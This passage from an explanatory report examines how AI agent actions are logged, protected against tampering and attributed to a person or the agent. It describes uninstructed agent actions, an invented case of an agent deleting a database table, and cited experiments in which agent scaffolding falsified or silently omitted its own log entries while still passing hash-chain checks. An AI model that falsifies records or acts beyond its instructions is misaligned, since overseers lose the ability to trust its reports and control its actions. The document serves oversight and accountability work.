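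The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 covers the same high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

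### Draft standards and US guidance

The ISO/IEC draft on logging supplies much of the technical detail for the European draft. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither was finalized, with the ISO/IEC text at its final draft and the European text out for comment.

In the 2025 version, ISO/IEC lists the possible parts of a log entry as a timestamp, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level. The source can be a user or a component, and one example event is a person overriding the system. VDE summarizes the required contents as mostly details of errors and how the system handled them, with user IDs "where privacy permits". A company could use the standard's structure to build a log that shows who acted, but it could probably also comply without doing so.

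The draft also defines "transfer of control". It defines a controller as an authorized human or other outside agent that exercises control over the AI system, so a log entry for a transfer would show who was supervising the agent but not whether the agent or the supervisor deleted the table.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are more specific about agents, with fields for the agent's identity and version, the conversation and the model. Message text is not recorded by default because it is likely to contain sensitive information. If a company turns recording on, each message carries a role, such as "user" or "tool", which roughly indicates where it came from. The conventions have no agent field for an approval, a delegation of authority, or who or what started a mode change. A company can add its own fields, but other companies' tools may not recognize them. Greptime (2026) reported in May that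 the conventions were still in development and that nearly every recent release had changed them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has come closest to asking for the right fields. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to distinguish agents from humans, link each agent to the user who delegated authority to it, and track where prompts and other inputs came from. NIST also asks how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorization. If the project answers those questions well, its guidance could settle most disputes within a company over who acted. The project would not initially cover agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would have been little help to Services Australia.

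The paper is a request for ideas, not a standard. It drew more than 600 formal responses. The demonstration project was still only planned when Galluzzo announced a November talk about it in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has also published a blog post on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). A separate NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, is developing security controls for single agents and groups of agents. Its title follows a September executive order that directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

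*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is voluntary guidance for developers that train or test highly capable agents, and its practices include collecting and retaining evidence. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The invented deletion could therefore be a control incident in the third story but not in the second, so a developer can't apply the definition reliably without recording the origin of each input.

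### What two cloud companies log

Microsoft's agent automatically logs nine types of event, including every tool call and every approval or rejection. AWS recommends seven fields for any agent's log: time, trace, agent, session, type of operation, outcome and "decision rationale". The rationale is useful mainly as a lead for investigators to follow up.

| | OpenTelemetry | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
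| Agent's identity | ID, name and version, where available | ID and name | ID |
| Person's identity | No agent field | Not among the fields common to all events | Not among the seven fields |
| Mode | No agent field | "Autonomous" or "review", for each incident it handles | Not among the seven fields |
| Approval | No agent field | Yes | Not among the seven fields |

In the invented deletion, an agent ID on the command would rule out the first story if the log reliably distinguished the agent's commands from the engineer's. The seven AWS fields could therefore narrow the three stories to two. AWS's own services capture more, including tool calls and reasoning, which might show that the idea for the deletion did not come from the ticket.

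Microsoft's log would probably record more, because a click on "approve" should leave its own entry. Its documentation lists the contents of a tool call in detail but not those of an approval. A customer who wants to know what the person saw on the screen should check before an incident whether the log records it.

### Objections to logging this much

A log that shows how quickly each employee approves requests also lets an employer monitor them. Employers could replace names with codes until an incident occurs and promise not to use the log in performance reviews, but a company that holds both the log and the key matching codes to names can break that promise. Giving the key to someone outside the employee's management would be safer. Workers can also benefit from a detailed log, since it can clear them as well as incriminate them.

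Developers have a fair claim to keep system prompts and model reasoning from competitors. But the log fields that show who acted, like the record of a car's mode changes, reveal very little about how the software works. Investigators need the prompts and reasoning mainly to explain why an agent acted, and they could examine them under a confidentiality agreement or on the developer's premises.

Theft is harder to guard against. A full record gathers customer data, business plans and details of internal systems in one place, so a thief may learn more about the company than most employees know. Deleting the full text after a few weeks limits the damage, but the company may then be unable to explain harm it discovers later. That seems acceptable for most office work if the company keeps the event record much longer. The event record is small, should contain few secrets, and is usually enough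 to show who acted.

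## Protecting the log against alteration and proving what ran

A log can have every field an investigator needs and still be misleading, because somebody may change an entry or an entry may never reach the log. An intruder may want to hide a break-in, the deployer may be facing a lawsuit, and the developer may prefer that a user take the blame for what its model did. The agent can also damage the log by accident, for example by deleting a folder of old files that includes it.

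The first precaution is to run the recorder on a separate machine under its own credentials, out of reach of the system it records. The agent's account should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them. Few agents work this way. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks (ready-made software for running agents) and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

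A separate recorder protects the log from the agent, but the deployer's administrators can usually change anything on the company's machines. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders who rely on a log kept inside the company still have to trust the company.

### Hash chains

A hash is a kind of checksum, often 32 bytes long. The formula for computing it is public, but nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. In a hash chain, the recorder computes each new hash from the latest entry and the previous hash:

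> h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the formula, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it. The table shows three entries from the invented example of the deleted orders table, with made-up four-character hashes. Someone later changes entry 2 to read "Approval: engineer clicked approve".

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
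|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command submitted: delete orders table | 3f7a | 3f7a |
| 2 | Approval: automatic, nothing displayed | b21c | e904 |
| 3 | Command executed, 48,211 rows deleted | 77d0 | 5ac8 |

If the editor changes only the text, anyone who recomputes the second hash gets e904 instead of the stored b21c. If the editor also replaces b21c with e904, the third hash no longer matches. But an editor who holds the whole log can recompute the third hash too, and the altered chain then passes every check. Recomputing the hashes takes no secret knowledge, and a computer can rebuild a million entries in seconds.

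The company can rule this out by regularly sending its latest hash to an outside party, who doesn't need to see the log. If an auditor had received 77d0 that afternoon, the rebuilt chain, which ends in 5ac8, would not match it.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these protections on a log of 10,000 simulated events. The chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on that entry. Only a comparison with hashes published elsewhere caught a deployer keeping two versions of the history, each consistent with itself.

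A deployer can still rewrite entries made since the last publication. If the system logs one event a second and publishes after every 100 events, up to 100 seconds of entries are exposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish to a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers, and estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. They argue that only a blockchain frees the two sides from having to agree in advance on whom to trust. That is true in principle, but a court would probably also accept a hash held by an established auditor, so most companies could do without the blockchain.

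### Merkle trees, timestamps and changing keys

A hash chain is awkward for proving a single entry. To show a bank that one payment is in the log, the company would also have to hand over every later entry, because the bank needs them to recompute the final hash.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The recorder hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries takes 20 rounds. To check one payment, the bank needs the entry and one partner hash from each round. The 20 partner hashes are 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. The bank uses them and the entry to recompute the root, then compares the result with the root the company published.

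This proves that the entry was in the log when the company published the root. It doesn't prove that the entry is true, or that the company has shown the bank every entry that matters. Public logs of the certificates that identify websites already use this method at very large scale.

Hashing also allows old data to be deleted. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that erases an entry's encrypted contents but keeps its place in the chain. The company can then delete sensitive text after a few weeks and still show that nobody has altered the rest.

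A trusted timestamp shows that an entry existed by a certain time. The company sends a hash of the entry to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. The authority receives only the hash, so it can't check whether the entry is true. If someone writes a false entry on Friday about a payment on Monday, it still gets a valid Friday timestamp, although the four-day gap should make an investigator suspicious.

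A recorder can protect old log entries from undetected changes by replacing its secret key after each entry. It adds a code to each entry that only someone with the current key could compute, then hashes that key to make the next one and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over at entry 500 finds only that entry's key and can't work backward to the earlier ones, so they can't change the first 499 entries without detection. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent sessions, traces this idea to the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey.

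The intruder can still write false entries from then on. A deployer that keeps a copy of the first key can also compute all the later ones, so somebody else should hold the first key.

### Missing entries

None of these methods can show that every event reached the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that compares two versions of the same month. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission, which its log omits. The log is identical in both versions, including every hash and signature, so no test of the log alone can show which one happened.

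Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by making a working agent's scaffolding falsify its own log in 28 runs. The scaffolding left out a reply from the model in half of the runs and invented a sentence in the other half. The log's hash chain passed verification every time. A second log, kept outside the scaffolding, revealed all the falsifications.

A log can omit actions even when nobody intends to deceive. Dai and colleagues also ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, without modifying it. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. When the model requested several calls at once, the software rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The logs looked complete, and nothing in them was false.

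Sequence numbers are the simplest partial remedy. If a log jumps from entry 41 to entry 43, entry 42 is missing. But no gap appears if an event was never numbered or if entries were cut from the end of the log, though an outsider who knows how many entries there should be can detect the cut.

A better remedy is to compare the log with a record that someone else keeps. In a further test, Dai and colleagues set their comparison rules before collecting the data. Using their second log, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and had no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The company that served the model also kept copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the second log exactly. But in the Medicare case, OpenAI both developed and ran the agent, so its copies would not have been independent.

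The service the agent acted on can also keep the second record. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a company's signed agent log lists three emails with attachments, but its mail gateway delivered four from the same account. Comparing the two records reveals the fourth email but not who sent it. The agent may have sent it without logging it, or a person may have used the account.

The strictest remedy is to block any action that lacks a receipt from the log. The agent would hold no passwords and would send each request to a gateway, which would record it, obtain a signed receipt and only then carry it out. If the bookkeeper's agent had worked this way, a payment without a log entry could not have come through the gateway. This works only if the agent has no other route to the bank, such as a browser where the bookkeeper is already logged in. The agent would also stop working whenever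 the log did, which a hospital might find unacceptable.

### Attesting the software

Attestation can show an outsider what software a machine was running, including whether a gateway was the approved version. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, defines the roles. Suppose a bank accepts payment orders only from agents behind an approved gateway:

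1. The bank is the relying party. It asks the company's server for proof, and the request includes a random number so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. The server is the attester. A secure chip in it measures the software, which means computing a hash of what the machine loaded. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The signed report is the evidence.
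3. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with those of approved software.
4. The bank uses the verifier's result to decide whether to accept the order.

A measurement of the program may not cover the model, because a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are usually stored in separate files. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) solves this by putting the expected hashes of those files inside the measured software, which loads a model only if its files match. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) goes further by using a single signature to cover the model, its input, the system prompt and the output.

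Investigators could use a signature like that to determine whether a developer had changed the model or the system prompt before an incident. But it identifies the model only by its hash, so they can test the model only if somebody has kept the matching files. The signature also doesn't show that the output caused the action, since a person could have typed the same command.

The technology is already in commercial use. Microsoft's Azure runs a service with a public list of approved model, software and system prompt versions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after some tuning, models can run almost as fast on protected Nvidia chips as on unprotected ones.

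The hardware's security is a bigger concern. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted signing keys from fully updated servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They could then forge attestations, and they passed Nvidia's check while running AI software with no protection. The attack requires physical access to a machine. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope for their products, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from an older AMD server chip without physical access, using only software.

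An investigator should therefore ask who had access to the machine. Attestation from a large cloud provider's data center is fairly good evidence about a customer's software, because the customer can't touch the hardware. It is much weaker evidence in favor of a deployer that keeps the server in its own building.

### Recomputing the output

Investigators can also check which model produced an output by giving a trusted copy of the model the recorded input and output, and comparing the token it would have picked at each step with the recorded one. The copy always continues from the recorded text, so an early mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons, though it can when investigators replay an incident to find its cause.

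*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 98% of tokens match when two runs of a model use the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices, so about six mismatches in a 300-token output would be unremarkable. With false alarms limited to 1%, the paper's method almost perfectly detected a heavily compressed version of a model from 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and some became hard to detect when the two runs used different hardware.

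The command that caused the harm may be only 20 tokens long, and many models would write the same one, so investigators would do better to test everything the model wrote during the session. They also need the seed and the weights, and with most commercial models only the developer has the weights.

A rerun can match the original exactly if the log includes enough technical detail. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced models' calculations down to the last bit when the type of chip, the software versions and settings, and the number of requests processed together were all the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so little extra logging is needed. According to *LLM-42* (2026), some popular software for running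 models now also offers repeatable output.

A cryptographic proof could in principle show which model ran without revealing its weights, but this is still far too slow for everyday use. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), running a 70-billion-parameter model once and proving only a sample of the calculation took about 13.9 hours.

Outsiders without the weights can test which model a service is running by sending it questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) clearly distinguished 16 models from one another using 250 requests per test. Occasional substitution is harder to detect. When a service used a different model for 10% of requests, the method in *API-TAIL* (2026) detected it between 33% and 100% of the time with 200 queries, depending on the model and the prompts. These tests show what a service is running when it is tested, so they can support a suspicion about what ran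 during an earlier incident but can't prove it.

### Proving that a person was present

An agent that controls a computer can click "approve" on the screen, but it can't press a button on a separate device. A hardware security key signs a request only after somebody touches it, so the signature shows that a person rather than the agent touched the key. If the key also requires a fingerprint or a PIN, the signature is better evidence of who that person was.

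Pressing the key doesn't show that the person understood the request or chose freely. The bookkeeper would have pressed it for the fraudulent payment too, because the screen didn't show the account number. An engineer who faces 200 requests a day can tap a key as thoughtlessly as they would click a mouse. Someone whose manager is standing behind them may feel unable to refuse.

Most keys have no screen, so a compromised computer could show the user one request and send the key a different one. The signature should therefore cover the full details of the action, and ideally a separate trusted device should display them. European rules already require something similar for many online payments, where the approval code must be specific to the amount and the payee.

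Zhao and colleagues distinguish a click from a permission. In one of their examples, an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the company's authorization server, which issues permissions, has none on file for it. The email broke company policy, which required a permission, though the user may still have wanted to send it.

A missing signature can be more informative than a signature. If the company in the invented deletion example had required a key press to sign every approval, the lack of a signature would have shown that nobody approved the command through the proper channel.

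### Proposals for signed agent records

Researchers and companies have proposed many formats for signed agent records since 2025. The largest difference between them is who writes the record.

In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that the agent acts on signs a receipt for each call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and adds it to a public log. A dishonest agent or deployer can't forge a receipt without the service's key. But whoever runs the log could leave out some receipts, and the ones they returned would still pass every check.

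*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, lets either the agent or a separate component write the log. The log uses a hash chain, with optional signatures and outside timestamps. In high-risk systems, it would have to record the decision to allow an action before the agent changed anything outside itself. An earlier version lacked this requirement, so a company could have recorded its approvals afterward and still complied.

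| Proposal | Who writes the record | Measured overhead | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | The deployer's recorder | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Prototype |
| Figuera | The service acted upon | About 0.45 milliseconds and 467 bytes per call, plus the time to reach the public log | Prototype, no services using it |
| Dai and colleagues | A process outside the scaffolding | 1.08 to 2.78 times the storage of the agent's own logs | Research test |
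| Sharif | The agent or a separate component | Not measured | Draft |

The overhead is too small to explain the lack of adoption. If an agent made 8,000 calls a day, Figuera's receipts would take the services about 3.6 seconds of processing and 3.7 MB of storage in total. Services have little reason to issue receipts for somebody else's agent, which Figuera acknowledges is the harder problem. Banks might issue them, because they already have to resolve payment disputes.

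Signed receipts would have helped in some of the earlier cases. At Key Largo, Tesla's server acknowledged the collision snapshot minutes after the crash, but the police had no readable copy of the acknowledgment. If the car had also sent a signed receipt to an outside log, the Florida Highway Patrol could have shown in 2019 that Tesla had the file. In the Medicare case, Figuera's system would have produced nothing. It relies on the service finding the owner's encryption key in the agent's access token, and the agent got in without a token. Signed logs might not have settled the argument over Amazon's Kiro outage, since Amazon could have kept them private.

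The IETF drafts overlap heavily. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording an agent's conversations, and *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) combines attestation with entries in a public log. Singh (2026) proposes sealing a record of "who instructed what, when, and what actually happened", which is very close to what an investigator would ask. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts expire after six months unless renewed, so the number of drafts is weak evidence of how many companies will use them.

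AIMS, a draft on identity management for AI agents, has more standing because an IETF working group has adopted it. It requires tamper-evident audit records and states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". But Zhao and colleagues note that the draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet that minimum, pass every test for tampering, and still not show which account the bookkeeper's agent had paid.
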